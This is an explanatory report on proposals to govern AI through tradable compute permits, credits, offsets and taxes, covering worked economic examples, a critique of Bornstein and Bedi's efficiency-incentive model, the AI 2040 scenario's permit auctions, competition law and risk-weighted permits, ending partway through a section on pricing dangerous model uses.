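# Tradable permits, credits and offsets for AI risk and compute

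## What permits, credits, offsets and certificates are, and what has been proposed for AI

Tradable permits, credits and offsets are tools of pollution policy. A government makes the right to emit scarce, or makes a proven reduction worth money, and lets firms buy and sell, instead of telling each factory how much it may emit. The European Union has run the best-known scheme, a market in carbon emissions, since 2005. Several writers have since proposed similar tools for artificial intelligence, and most of them want to apply these to compute, the computing work used to train and run AI systems. Engineers measure compute in chip-hours or in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs.

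Some proposals are motivated by concern about electricity, or about universities and small firms that can't afford the chips. Others are motivated by fear of catastrophe, since a very capable system might help someone build a biological weapon or escape its developers' control. The proposals all use the same terms, which are easy to confuse because permits and credits look alike when traded but have quite different effects on the total amount of the regulated activity.

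### Two firms and a cap

A *permit*, also called an allowance, is a tradable right to use one unit of something with a capped total. Suppose two firms, Alder and Birch, each emit 80 units of a pollutant a year. The regulator caps their combined emissions at 100 units and gives each firm 50 permits. Alder can cut up to 60 units at $10 each. Birch has older equipment, so each unit it cuts costs $30.

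If the firms can't trade, each must cut 30 units, which costs Alder $300 and Birch $900, or $1,200 in total. If they can trade, Alder can cut 60 units for $600, emit only 20, and sell its 30 spare permits to Birch at, say, $20 each. Birch then goes on emitting 80. The cuts now cost $600 in total, half as much as before, and both firms save money, since Birch pays $600 instead of $900 and Alder's sales cover its whole bill. Total emissions are still 100. Trade moves the cuts to wherever they are cheapest, and it can't raise the total because nobody can create a 101st permit. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) includes a ban on creating extra permits in its definition of such a system, along with harsh penalties for any firm that exceeds its allowances.

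A *credit* is a tradable unit that a firm earns by doing better than a baseline, with no limit on how many the regulator can issue. Suppose the regulator replaces the cap with a baseline of 80 for each firm. A firm earns one credit for each unit below its baseline and must buy one for each unit above it. Alder cuts to 20 and earns 60 credits, which Birch buys to expand to 140. The total is still 160. When a third firm, Cedar, opens with its own baseline of 80, the total rises to 240, even though every firm complies. Under the cap, Cedar would have had to buy its permits from the other two.

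An *offset* is a credit from an activity elsewhere, which the buyer uses to cancel harm it continues to cause. Birch might pay a landowner abroad to leave a forest standing and set the carbon in the trees against its own emissions. A *certificate* is a document stating that a firm met a standard or produced a certain quantity. Some certificates are traded, such as those for renewable electricity, while others only give the holder legal protection. A 2025 proposal by Ball, which Bornstein and Bedi summarise, is for the second kind. AI companies could opt into safety certification by private bodies under government oversight, in return for protection from damages claims when other people misuse their products.

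### What can go wrong with a credit

A credit is only as reliable as its *baseline*, the estimate of what would have happened without the scheme, and nobody can observe that. Suppose Alder had already ordered a new furnace and would have emitted 50 units anyway. Then 30 of its 60 credits fail the test of *additionality*, the condition that the credited activity would not have happened without the payment. The regulator has *over-credited* Alder, meaning it has issued more credits than the real reduction justifies. Without the scheme, the two firms would have emitted 50 and 80 units, or 130 in total. With it, they emit 20 and 140, or 160 in total. The scheme has therefore increased pollution by 30 units, even though its accounts balance.

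*Leakage* occurs when a restricted activity moves to firms, places or forms that the scheme does not cover, as when Birch closes a steel plant and imports the same steel from a country without a cap. Bornstein and Bedi say that many leading carbon markets, including those of the EU, China, California and South Korea, hand out free allowances because of fears of leakage. *Permanence* is the requirement that a reduction last. If the forest burns down five years later, its carbon goes back into the air, where Birch's emissions remain. *Double counting* occurs when two parties claim the same reduction, for instance when Birch counts the forest and the landowner's government also counts it towards a national target.

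A cap avoids most of this problem because the regulator doesn't have to estimate what firms would have used otherwise. It still has to measure what they do use, which is hard, and leakage is still a problem.

### Why compute is the thing to count

Any of these schemes needs a unit. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the argument for compute that later proposals draw on, though it credits Hwang (2018) with seeing compute's importance earlier. Data, algorithms and compute are the three main technical inputs to AI development. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, and many people can use them at once, but chips are physical objects. The paper derives four useful properties of compute from that and from the way the industry makes chips.

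Large-scale compute is detectable, since a big training run often needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power. It is excludable because a supplier can refuse to hand over a chip, whereas a leaked model is very hard to take back. It is also quantifiable, so a company can report a number and an outsider can check it. Its supply is concentrated, with a handful of companies dominating chip design, chip fabrication and the lithography machines that print the circuits. A permit market cannot work without quantifiability, since a permit for an amount that nobody can measure is worthless. The other three properties affect whether anyone can enforce the count.

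Regulators already use training compute to decide which AI developers get extra scrutiny. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP has become a standard threshold. Only a few companies can carry out training runs of that size, and only once or twice a year, so the burden on everyone else stays low. However, a threshold of this kind does not limit the total amount of compute used.

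Training is also only part of the compute that AI uses. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that a typical exchange with a chatbot takes about 8 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP on a model with half a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). At 2.5 billion prompts a day, the figure they use for OpenAI, answering users takes roughly 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP a year, about as much as they expect a leading training run to need soon. A cap on training alone could therefore leave about half of this compute uncovered.

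The bigger weakness of counting compute is that the harm from a FLOP depends on who uses it, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. Sastry and colleagues themselves warn that better algorithms and hardware erode compute limits over time, that some narrow models could be dangerous with little compute, and that controls give people a reason to evade them. Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes compute permits but concedes that "compute is not harm". The case for compute is that it is the best available thing to count, which is a weaker claim than saying it measures risk.

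### Taxes, the price-based alternative

A cap sets the total and leaves the price to the market, whereas a tax sets the price of each unit. If a regulator charged Alder and Birch $20 a unit, Alder would cut its 60 units, since cutting costs it only $10 a unit, and Birch would pay the tax and cut nothing. The total would be 100, the same as under the cap. But the regulator would need to know the firms' costs to choose a tax that produced that total. If cutting cost Alder $25 a unit, neither firm would cut and the total would stay at 160. A cap would still hold the total at 100, and the permit price would rise. Someone who thinks the total must not pass a certain point has good reason to prefer the cap.

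A Pigouvian tax is a charge on activity that harms third parties. For AI, Bornstein and Bedi discuss a 2024 proposal by Hebous and Vernon-Lin to tax data centres $0.052 per kilowatt-hour, and object that it would penalise sites running on clean power and encourage companies to move. They also suggest a deposit that a developer would get back, with interest, if its model caused no safety problems within a set period. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, survey taxes on compute, chips, energy and tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), but judge these taxes by how well they spread income and say little about safety.

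The tax closest to the subject here is one on training data. Sammet and Wale wrote it for a hackathon on slowing progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of thinking. They reject a flat fee per byte, because it would hit genomics, medical imaging, even a simple count of the commonest English words on the internet. Their fee depends on the amount of data and on the number of parameters in the model. In its simplest form, for a model trained from scratch and with no exemption threshold, it comes to

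tax = rate × parameters × bytes of training data,

with a rate that varies by type of data. They set the rate so that ChatGPT, which they take to have 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of training text, would owe $1 billion. That works out at roughly 1.3 × 10<sup>−16</sup> dollars per parameter per byte, and by their reckoning it is 200 times what the training run cost. A small model that detects skin cancer from images would owe very little at the same rate.

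A developer who trains an existing model further must count the data used in its earlier training, so nobody can avoid the tax by training in small instalments. Sammet and Wale prefer a fee that rises linearly with model size to one that rises steeply near a danger point. Suppose the authorities think AGI needs a certain number of parameters and set the fee for that size at a trillion dollars, but a developer builds AGI with half as many. A linear fee would be $500 billion, which is still unaffordable, while a steeply curved one might be only $1 million.

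Model size and data volume are among the main things that determine training compute, so this is close to a compute tax. The two differ when a developer makes many passes over the same data during training, which increases compute but not a fee based on dataset size.

A reader who commented on the proposal raised a more basic objection. Carbon taxes make sense because a thousand motorists do a thousand times the harm of one, and pay accordingly. The AI danger that Sammet and Wale have in mind could come from a single training run by one company. If so, there is no constant harm per unit for the tax to match, and a developer rich enough to pay the fee may go ahead. The objection also applies to permits, unless the cap is low enough to rule out the dangerous run.

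### The proposals side by side

Three proposals combine a cap with trade, and each caps something different. Bornstein and Bedi propose allowances for the compute that companies use to deploy models, to cut emissions and let academics and small firms earn money from efficiency. Christoph would cap the compute available for high-stakes training runs and require developers with weak safeguards to hold more permits for the same work. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026 in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040, caps the production of chips and robots.

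In that scenario, which Growiec and colleagues quote, governments sell permits to build compute or robots to the highest bidder, companies trade them freely, and the public receives the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". Growiec and colleagues regard this as a tax on capital plus a basic income, but say the tax is harder to evade because companies pay before they build anything. Rodriguez and Cox, in a podcast summary, say the cap would limit growth to one doubling a year, which is a fairly gentle limit. Ordinary consumer chips are a possible loophole. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* notes that if their production looked set to reach about twice its present level, the plan is to consider extending cap-and-trade to them or redesigning them so that they can't train AI.

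Other schemes have no cap. *risk tokens economic security in ai safety*, a LessWrong post, would put a shifting price on dangerous uses of a model, such as help with bioweapons, so that the price limits those uses. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* starts with insurance and arrives at catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a disaster happens. For contrast, the table also includes a cap without trading. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) would hold research on making AI more capable to a fixed share of compute, 15 per cent in their main estimate, so the amount could still grow with a company's stock of chips.

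| Author | Date | What is traded | What is capped | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sammet and Wale | 2023 at the earliest | Nothing (a tax) | Nothing | Catastrophic risk, by slowing AGI |
| Ball | 2025 | Nothing (a certificate earns legal protection) | Nothing | Safety and security standards |
| Bornstein and Bedi | January 2026 | Compute allowances | Compute for deployment | Energy use and access |
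| Christoph | Undated | Risk-weighted compute permits | Compute for high-stakes training | Risk from frontier AI; access for poorer countries |
| AI Futures Project | July 2026 | Permits to build compute and robots | Production of both | Catastrophic risk; income distribution |
| *risk tokens economic security in ai safety* | Undated | Priced access to dangerous uses | Nothing | Catastrophic risk |
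| AI Frontiers | Undated | Catastrophe bonds | Nothing | Catastrophic risk |
| Larsen and Dean | November 2026 | Nothing | Share of compute for capabilities research | Catastrophic risk, by delay |

### What exists in December 2026

We know of no permit, credit or offset scheme for AI risk that has been enacted or piloted. AI 2040, the most detailed of the plans, describes itself as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

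A market in compute does seem to be on its way, but it would work differently from these schemes. In August CME Group (2026), which runs derivatives exchanges, announced two compute futures, contracts that let a buyer or seller fix a future price today. Each stands for a month's rent of one Nvidia chip, the H100 or the newer B200. Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* explains that companies renting out chips can use the futures to insure themselves against falling prices, and companies that need chips can insure themselves against rising ones. Compute futures don't limit the amount of compute, because traders can write as many contracts as they like. If the contracts make data centres easier to finance, total compute may well go up.

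CME planned to launch compute futures on 5 October, but in August the US regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), asked for public comment first. One of its doubts is whether compute is standardised enough to trade as a commodity (Mondaq, *CFTC Seeks Comment On Listing Of Compute Derivatives*, 2026). A permit office that counted in chip-hours would face the same difficulty, since some chips do more computation in an hour than others. CME's chief executive complained that the prediction market Kalshi already offered something similar (Bautzer, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*, 2026). On 23 October he was still hoping for approval "sooner rather than later" (Basar, *CME on Track for Record Year*, 2026). By the end of that month the CFTC had received more than 100 responses, and exchanges were still preparing to launch (Srinivasan, *CFTC weighs approach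 to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*, 2026).

Unlike futures, a permit scheme would need a trustworthy record of how much compute each company uses and for what. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every limit on AI research short of switching off the chips depends on such a record, with outside auditors to check it. His proposal, published in November 2026, is for a first step.

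## How a market in compute permits would work

If a regulator had a trustworthy record of every company's compute use, it could run a permit market in yearly cycles. It would choose what one permit covers, decide how many to issue, distribute them to companies and let the companies trade. At the end of the year, it would collect enough permits from each company to cover the compute that company had used. Most of this is bookkeeping, but a mistake at any step can produce a market that runs smoothly without limiting compute use.

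### The yearly cycle

A permit might cover an hour on a chip, a number of FLOP, an amount of electricity, or the right to build a chip. Converting between these units is difficult, partly because the same chip can have more than one performance rating. Bornstein and Bedi rate Nvidia's H100 chip at 133.8 teraFLOP (trillion operations) per second. Nvidia also publishes a rating of about 990 for the same chip's tensor cores, the circuits that do most AI arithmetic. An hour on one H100 counts as 4.8 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP by the first rating and about 3.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> by the second. If permits were counted in FLOP, a company that could choose the lower rating could run its chips about seven times as long on the same permits. The regulator would therefore have to publish a single conversion table and update it for every new chip.

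A permit to use compute runs out with use, but a company needs only one permit to build a chip, and the chip can then run for years on any job.

Carbon regulators usually lower their cap each year. A compute regulator might let its cap rise, but more slowly than the industry would grow without a cap. It would have to guess the industry's growth in advance. If it guesses too high, companies have more permits than they want and the permits are worthless, as happened in several carbon markets.

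Companies usually trade permits on a central exchange, such as the European Energy Exchange, where everyone can see the price. At the end of the year each company hands in permits to cover its use, the regulator cancels them, and a company that falls short pays a penalty. The penalty has to be well above the permit price. If Birch could pay $15 for each missing permit and owe nothing more, it would never pay Alder $20 for one, and the cap would turn into a $15 tax. One remedy is to make Birch pay the penalty and also hand in the missing permits the following year.

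Many schemes also let companies *bank* unused permits for later years. This does little harm with carbon, since a tonne emitted next year warms the planet about as much as a tonne emitted now. But banking compute permits could do a lot of harm if the danger lies in one very large training run. A company that gets 30 permits a year and saves them for three years could use 120 on a single run in the fourth, which is more than the whole industry's cap of 100. A regulator worried about large runs would need to make permits expire or set a separate limit on the size of a run.

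### Who gets the permits

The regulator could have auctioned all 100 permits instead of giving Alder and Birch 50 each for free. Birch would bid up to $30 for each of the 80 permits it needs, because cutting a unit of emissions costs it $30. Alder would pay whatever it had to for the 20 units it can't cut, but no more than $10 for each additional permit. At any price between $10 and $30, Birch buys 80 and Alder buys 20, so emissions are the same as with free permits and trade. But at $20 each, the government collects $2,000 that the companies would have kept if the permits were free.

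In a market that works well, the way permits are allocated affects who gets the money but not how much compute each company uses. This stops being true once a company can get more free permits by changing its behaviour.

*Grandfathering* gives companies free permits based on their past use. Bornstein and Bedi write the rule as A = γ × H, where A is the number of permits a company gets, H is its use in a base period, and γ is a fraction below one. With γ at 0.9, a company that used 80 units gets 72 permits. They report that grandfathering curbs emissions, but that policymakers prefer other methods, which encourage more investment in efficient technology.

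The base period is a particular problem for AI. Epoch AI estimates that the energy used to train leading models has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2020 (cited in Bornstein and Bedi). At that rate, use two years ago was about a sixth of use today, so the regulator would have to scale all permits up, and a company founded since then would get none. If the regulator announced the base period in advance, companies would also have a reason to increase their use during it.

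A *benchmark* gives free permits according to how much a company produces, at a standard rate per unit of output:

A = O × B × C.

O is the company's output, B is the benchmark rate and C is an "assistance factor", normally 1. If a steelmaker produces 1,000 tonnes of steel and the benchmark is 1.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, it gets 1,500 permits. If it emits 1.2 tonnes per tonne of steel, it needs 1,200 and can sell the other 300. Regulators try to set B to reward the better companies, for instance by basing it on the most efficient 10 per cent for each product. They can raise C for a company that runs on clean power or might move abroad, and lower it for one that broke last year's rules or abused a monopoly.

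An *auction* allocates permits without relying on a company's past record or a benchmark. Newcomers bid on the same terms as everyone else, though often against much richer rivals. But companies must pay for every permit, which gives them more reason to leave. Bornstein and Bedi call such departures "AI leakage" and choose free permits because of them.

| Method | A company's permits depend on | Total | Who gets the permits' value | Newcomers |
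|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfathering | Past use | Fixed | Existing companies | Must buy from rivals |
| Benchmark | Output and a standard rate | Can rise with output | Companies, in proportion to output | Get permits as they grow |
| Auction | Bids | Fixed | The government | Bid against existing companies |

### Bornstein and Bedi's model

Bornstein and Bedi would apply the benchmark formula to AI. Their permits cover power for deployment, meaning running finished models for users. They leave out training because they fear that capping all compute would damage leading research. Companies that use more than a set number of FLOP would have to take part. In the formula, O is the number of FLOP a company uses, perhaps averaged over two years, and B is the power allowed per FLOP. A company with a power allowance of A that needs E units of power per FLOP can then run F = A/E FLOP.

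They also offer a proof that the scheme reduces compute. A later version for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Position: We Need AI Efficiency Incentives for Accessibility and Sustainability*, drops cap-and-trade from the title but keeps the proposal and the claim that it "provably reduces computations".

The proof starts with a company that uses x FLOP a year. More compute gives better results, with diminishing returns, so Bornstein and Bedi write the remaining error as x<sup>−k</sup>, where k is a positive number that sets how fast the error falls. Each FLOP costs a, which covers electricity, cooling and so on. The company chooses x to make its utility as large as possible:

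u(x) = −x<sup>−k</sup> − ax.

One more unit of compute reduces the error by kx<sup>−(k+1)</sup> and costs a. The company keeps adding compute until the two are equal, which gives

x* = (k/a)<sup>1/(k+1)</sup>.

Now give the company permits for F FLOP and let it sell y of them at a price b each, with a negative y meaning that it buys. Its utility becomes −x<sup>−k</sup> − ax + by, and x + y can't exceed F. As long as permits have a positive price, the company won't leave any idle, so it sells whatever it doesn't use and y = F − x. Each FLOP now costs it a plus the b it could have earned by selling the permit. The best choice is therefore

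x* = (k/(a + b))<sup>1/(k+1)</sup>,

which is always smaller than before, because a + b is larger than a.

If k = 1 and a = b = 0.01, the company uses 10 units without the scheme and about 7.07 with it, a fall of 29 per cent. If it received 10 permits, it also sells the 2.93 it doesn't need, and its utility rises from −0.2 to about −0.183. In Bornstein and Bedi's plots, too, use always falls, and a company is better off if its allowance is large enough. In this example, that means more than about 8.3 permits.

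### Why the proof doesn't hold for a whole market

The problem is that Bornstein and Bedi assume the price, b, rather than deriving it from trade between companies. It is 0.01 throughout one set of plots and the square root of a in another.

Suppose ten identical companies each have 10 permits. At a price of 0.01, each company wants to sell 2.93 permits and none wants to buy. The price falls to zero, where none wants to sell. Each company then uses 10 units, as it did without the scheme.

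If the regulator gives each company 8 permits instead, the price rises until each company wants to use exactly 8. With k = 1 that means 1/8² = a + b, so b is 0.015625 − 0.01, or about 0.0056. Use falls by 20 per cent because the regulator issued fewer permits than the companies wanted. The theorem is correct for a single company facing a fixed price, but for a whole industry, total use equals the number of permits or what companies would have used anyway, whichever is smaller.

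The gain in utility mostly disappears too. The companies buy permits from one another, so the payments cancel out across the industry, and each company was already doing as well as it could without the scheme. With 8 permits each, all ten end up with a utility of −0.205 instead of −0.2. Some companies can still gain if they differ, but only at the expense of the buyers. In this model, the companies as a group can't gain from a cap, and its benefits, such as lower emissions, go to other people.

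There is a second problem, which comes from the allocation formula. The proof treats F as fixed, but the formula gives a company more permits when it uses more FLOP. Let r be the permits a company earns per FLOP divided by the permits it needs per FLOP, which is BC/E in Bornstein and Bedi's notation. If the regulator counts current use, F = rx, and putting this into their utility function gives

x* = (k/(a + b(1 − r)))<sup>1/(k+1)</sup>.

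A company that exactly meets the benchmark has r = 1. The permit price then doesn't affect how much compute it uses, and it uses 10 units again, because each FLOP earns as many permits as it uses up. A company that earns 25 per cent more permits than it needs would use about 11.5 units, which is more than with no scheme. One that earns 20 per cent fewer than it needs would use about 9.1. Averaging output over two years would delay and weaken this effect but not remove it.

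So the formula sets an efficiency standard. If every company doubled its FLOP, the total number of permits would eventually double. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to tighten as companies improve, "thereby reducing the total number of FLOPs used", but a tighter benchmark only reduces the power used per FLOP. They report that Google cut its emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold, while emissions from AI kept rising because people used it more. A regulator could fix the formula by shrinking every company's allocation by the same percentage until the total fits under a fixed cap. That would make it a real cap-and-trade scheme, though with tighter limits than the paper suggests.

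The benefits for small companies also look doubtful. Only companies above the FLOP threshold get permits, so a university lab or a small start-up below it would have nothing to sell, and a start-up just above it would have little. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that OpenAI uses 850,000 kilowatt-hours a day to answer users. Suppose OpenAI exactly meets the benchmark, and a start-up delivers 1 per cent as many FLOP using 20 per cent less electricity per FLOP. The start-up could sell permits for 1,700 kilowatt-hours a day. If permits sold for 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly what the electricity itself might cost, it would earn about $62,000 a year. By Bornstein and Bedi's estimate of chip costs, the chips for a service of that size would cost $36 million.

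For someone worried about catastrophic risk, the bigger concern is that the scheme limits the wrong activity. A company that runs short of deployment permits can move its chips to training, which needs none. The AI Futures Project's tentative proposals of August 2026 for regulation within the US would do the opposite. One option, according to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto 2026), is to make companies devote a minimum share of their compute, perhaps 70 per cent, to serving outside users, which would leave less for building more capable systems. Bornstein and Bedi were trying to reduce energy use and help smaller companies, so their scheme doesn't fail by their own standards, but it would do little to slow a race towards more powerful AI and might speed it up.

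### The permits in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, includes a permit market that limits what companies build. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without government action, but the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, declare their large holdings of chips and pause all training runs. Research restarts in 2030 under shared rules, and by 2032 AI is driving extremely fast economic growth.

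At that point the countries in the deal confine AI-run industry to special economic zones, which they monitor much as they monitor data centres. They also limit the production of robots and chips. The US cap for 2032 is 80 million robots and computing hardware equivalent to 5 billion H100 chips. Companies want far more, so permits become the main obstacle to expansion, and a permit for one robot costs about $200,000.

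Rodriguez and Cox give the permitted growth rate as one doubling a year, but in the scenario itself the countries cap production at fourfold growth a year, which is two doublings. After three years, production would be 64 times as high with fourfold growth, compared with eight times as high with one doubling a year.

The lower figure may describe how compute actually grows later in the scenario, although the rule as written is still fourfold. Hamamoto reports that the US gets 35 per cent of the world's compute and robots, China 20 per cent and everyone else 45 per cent. If the US cap of 5 billion is 35 per cent of the world total, that total is about 14 billion in 2032. Hamamoto puts it at 60 billion in 2034, about four times as much, which means it roughly doubles each year.

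Webull's *New Think Tank Forecast Sparks Jim Chanos' SpaceX Jab* quotes the scenario's rule that most US revenue from permit auctions goes "to all American adults" as the Citizen's Dividend. In Hamamoto's summary, the dividend starts at $45,000 a person in 2032 and reaches about $1 million by 2035, in 2025 dollars. People outside the US get an average of $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035. The scenario's writers call these smaller payments a concession to political reality.

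The US has roughly 270 million adults, so the 2032 dividend would cost about $12 trillion. Permits for 80 million robots at $200,000 each would raise $16 trillion, so the figures are consistent if every robot needs a new permit that year. By 2035 the dividend would cost about $270 trillion a year, around nine times current US GDP.

In this scenario, direct rules rather than permits hold back superintelligence, first through the pause in training in 2029 and then through a halt to more capable AI in 2035, when systems match the best human experts. The cap slows the growth of the physical economy around these systems, and the auction determines who can expand and who gets the money.

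### Objections to the growth rate and the deal

James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, has criticised the scenario's economics. Hamamoto quotes him as doubting that there is any way to get 50 per cent growth in a single year "that isn't really science fantasy". He notes that even 50 per cent over five years would be extraordinary for an economy as rich as America's. The scenario's writers reply that the numbers come from their own economic model and are uncertain, but they are confident that AI will transform the economy enough for governments to build up enormous public funds.

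Even so, the dividend pays out only if the growth forecast is roughly right. If growth turns out much slower, companies may not want to build four times as many robots and chips each year. The cap would then have no effect, as in the example of the ten companies with 10 permits each. Nobody would need to buy permits, the price would fall to zero, and there would be little revenue to share out.

Others may worry that fourfold growth is too fast. If the deal collapsed after several years of it, the countries would restart their race with vastly more compute than they started with, and AI could improve much more quickly. The plan tries to address this by making the compute easy to destroy. According to Hamamoto, the US and China would put new data centres where the other could attack them, with China building in Canada and the US in Mongolia. A later race could also be less dangerous than an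 early one if researchers had learned more about controlling AI by then. Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, grants that a slower pace would be better but asks whether anyone could achieve it.

Politics may be a harder problem than economics. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that *AI 2040* gives its own plan only a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening. It also estimates a 48 per cent chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Friedman argues that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs.

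Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, told Lawfare that the scenario was deliberately a bit optimistic about governments' choices. Zvi replies to some of the sceptics that if they are right, they should "get cracking" on an alternative. These are good reasons to discuss the plan, but they don't make the deal easier to negotiate.

The countries would have to agree on how to divide the permits. Shares based on population would favour China, which has about 17 per cent of the world's people to America's 4 per cent. Shares based on existing stocks would favour the US for chips and China for robots. The scenario's split gives the US more than eight times its share of world population, and it's hard to see why China or India would accept that unless they feared the alternative more. Negotiators would also have to agree on what counts as a robot. They could leave robots out of the first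 deal and add them a year or two later, which would remove one of the hardest parts of the first negotiation.

The AI Futures Project has since suggested that countries might start with domestic rules and then expand them into an international deal. Hamamoto lists four options in that proposal, none of which is tradable permits: a pause, minimum shares of compute for outside users and safety work, a limit on which models companies may use to automate AI research, and a maximum level of risk.

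### A market with very few buyers

Permit markets work best with many traders, none of whom can move the price. Bornstein and Bedi themselves call advanced AI an oligopoly, a market that a few companies dominate. In such a market, the price depends heavily on bargaining. Alder and Birch agreed on $20 a permit, but any price between $10 and $30 would have suited both, and there was no third trader to narrow the range. With five or six large companies, a single company could move the price sharply by starting or postponing a big training run.

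A large company might also hold on to permits to keep a competitor out. Suppose Cedar, the newcomer, now needs 20 permits and will pay $40 for each. Birch holds 80 and could sell Cedar 20 for $800. Birch would then have to spend $600 to cut its emissions by 20 units, leaving a gain of $200. But if competition from Cedar would reduce Birch's profits by more than $200, Birch does better to refuse. Banking makes refusing even cheaper, because Birch can save permits it doesn't need this year and use them later.

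Bornstein and Bedi's model can't show any of this, because a company with no compute has a utility of minus infinity in their formula and so would pay any price for permits. A real start-up that couldn't afford permits would close or never open.

A regulator could limit the problem by restricting how many permits one company may hold, reserving some for newcomers, making permits expire, or publishing every trade. It could also use the assistance factor in the benchmark formula to give fewer free permits to a company that abused its position. But these rules have drawbacks. If permits expire, for example, companies can't save them for a year when permits are expensive, and prices may swing more.

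A cap can even raise existing companies' profits. If it limits how many answers AI companies can sell, they can charge more for each, as a cartel does when its members agree to produce less. Bornstein and Bedi's model leaves out this effect because it has no customers. Free permits would let the companies keep the extra profit, whereas an auction would return at least part of it to the public. That is a strong reason to prefer auctions in a market with so few companies, even though auctions increase the risk that some of them leave.

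### Why companies can't simply agree on a cap

Competition law makes it very risky for companies to set a cap among themselves and trade permits without a government, even if only a handful of companies matter. In the US, the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually treat a plain agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal in itself. In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements to limit "production, markets, technical development, or investment", a description that fits a private cap on compute well. The article allows exceptions for agreements that benefit consumers, but the companies would have to prove that theirs met several strict conditions.

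A good motive may not justify an agreement to limit competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public. The Court held that competitors can't defend such a restriction by claiming that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that agreed to train smaller models because a race was dangerous would be making a similar claim.

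The law treats a cap differently when a government sets it, because a company that obeys a statutory limit hasn't made an agreement with its competitors. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld a Californian programme that restricted raisin sales to keep prices up, because the state had imposed it. Later cases require a US state to set out its policy clearly and supervise it actively, so a state couldn't merely approve a cap that AI companies wrote and ran themselves. Congress can go further and write an exemption into federal law.

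Companies may also lobby together for a cap. Since a 1961 case about railways, the Supreme Court has generally protected joint efforts to persuade the government, even when the companies want a law that would hurt their competitors. Hamamoto reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The companies could lawfully make the same request, but they couldn't lawfully agree on the pace in private. Fixing their bids at the permit auction would also be illegal, even under a government cap.

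## Adjusting permits for how risky a developer is

An ordinary compute permit costs a careless developer the same as a careful one. Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who studies the economics of AI governance, wants to correct this with a *risk weight*, a multiplier that raises or lowers the number of permits a developer owes:

permits owed = compute used × risk weight.

The regulator would identify high-stakes training runs under the cap by their compute and other signs of what the model may be able to do. Independent evaluators would then test each developer's safeguards and the risk that people will misuse its models, and their findings would help set the weight. Christoph hopes this would make safety a cost that developers can cut by spending on evaluation and security, whereas it is now often a "public-relations claim".

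The case for some adjustment is strong because compute is such a rough measure of risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) advises regulators against basing high-stakes decisions directly on compute thresholds. The EU's AI Act uses compute as a first filter, requiring developers to evaluate models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. That filter can be rough because it selects models for closer study. In Christoph's scheme, the evaluation would also determine how much the developer pays, so it would have to withstand companies' efforts to pass it to save money.

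### What a wrong weight does to the cap

Christoph's article gives no scale of weights and names no tests, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose the regulator issues a developer 12 permits, each covering one unit of risk. If the developer's weight is 1.5, each unit of compute counts as 1.5 units of risk, so it can use 8 units of compute (8 × 1.5 = 12). If it improves its safeguards and its weight falls to 0.8, the same permits cover 15 units (15 × 0.8 = 12).

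If the safeguards are as good as the weight implies, the risk is still 12. The developer has gained 7 units of compute, and everyone else faces the same risk as before. Under a weighted cap, good safeguards let a developer use more compute, and total risk falls only if the regulator also lowers the cap.

Suppose the developer got its lower weight by passing a poor test, and its true weight is still 1.5. If it uses 15 units, the risk is 22.5, which is 1.875 times the intended limit. Risk also rises if the developer sells its spare permits instead of using them. If it stays at 8 units, it owes only 6.4 permits and can sell the other 5.6. A buyer with a weight of 1 can then train with 5.6 more units, which raises total risk to 17.6.

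A developer that wants to use 15 units owes 22.5 permits at the higher weight and 12 at the lower. If permits cost $20 million each, the lower weight saves it $210 million. That is a strong incentive, and the developer will look for the cheapest way to get the lower weight, which may be to improve its security or just to raise its test score.

Timing is another difficulty, because the permits cover training but evaluators can't fully test a model until the developer has trained it. The regulator would have to set a provisional weight from the developer's previous model and settle the difference after the run. Also, if the danger begins with runs above a certain size, the developers with the lowest weights are the ones that can afford runs that large.

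### Pricing dangerous uses instead of training

mhdempsey, in *Risk Tokens*, an essay that grew partly out of biosecurity research at the investment firm Compound, would put the price on what people do with a finished model. The company running the model would use a classifier, a program that screens requests and answers, and charge more for the ones that look dangerous. A general question about how proteins fold would cost the usual rate. Questions about making toxins would cost far more, and the price would climb exponentially if the customer kept trying.

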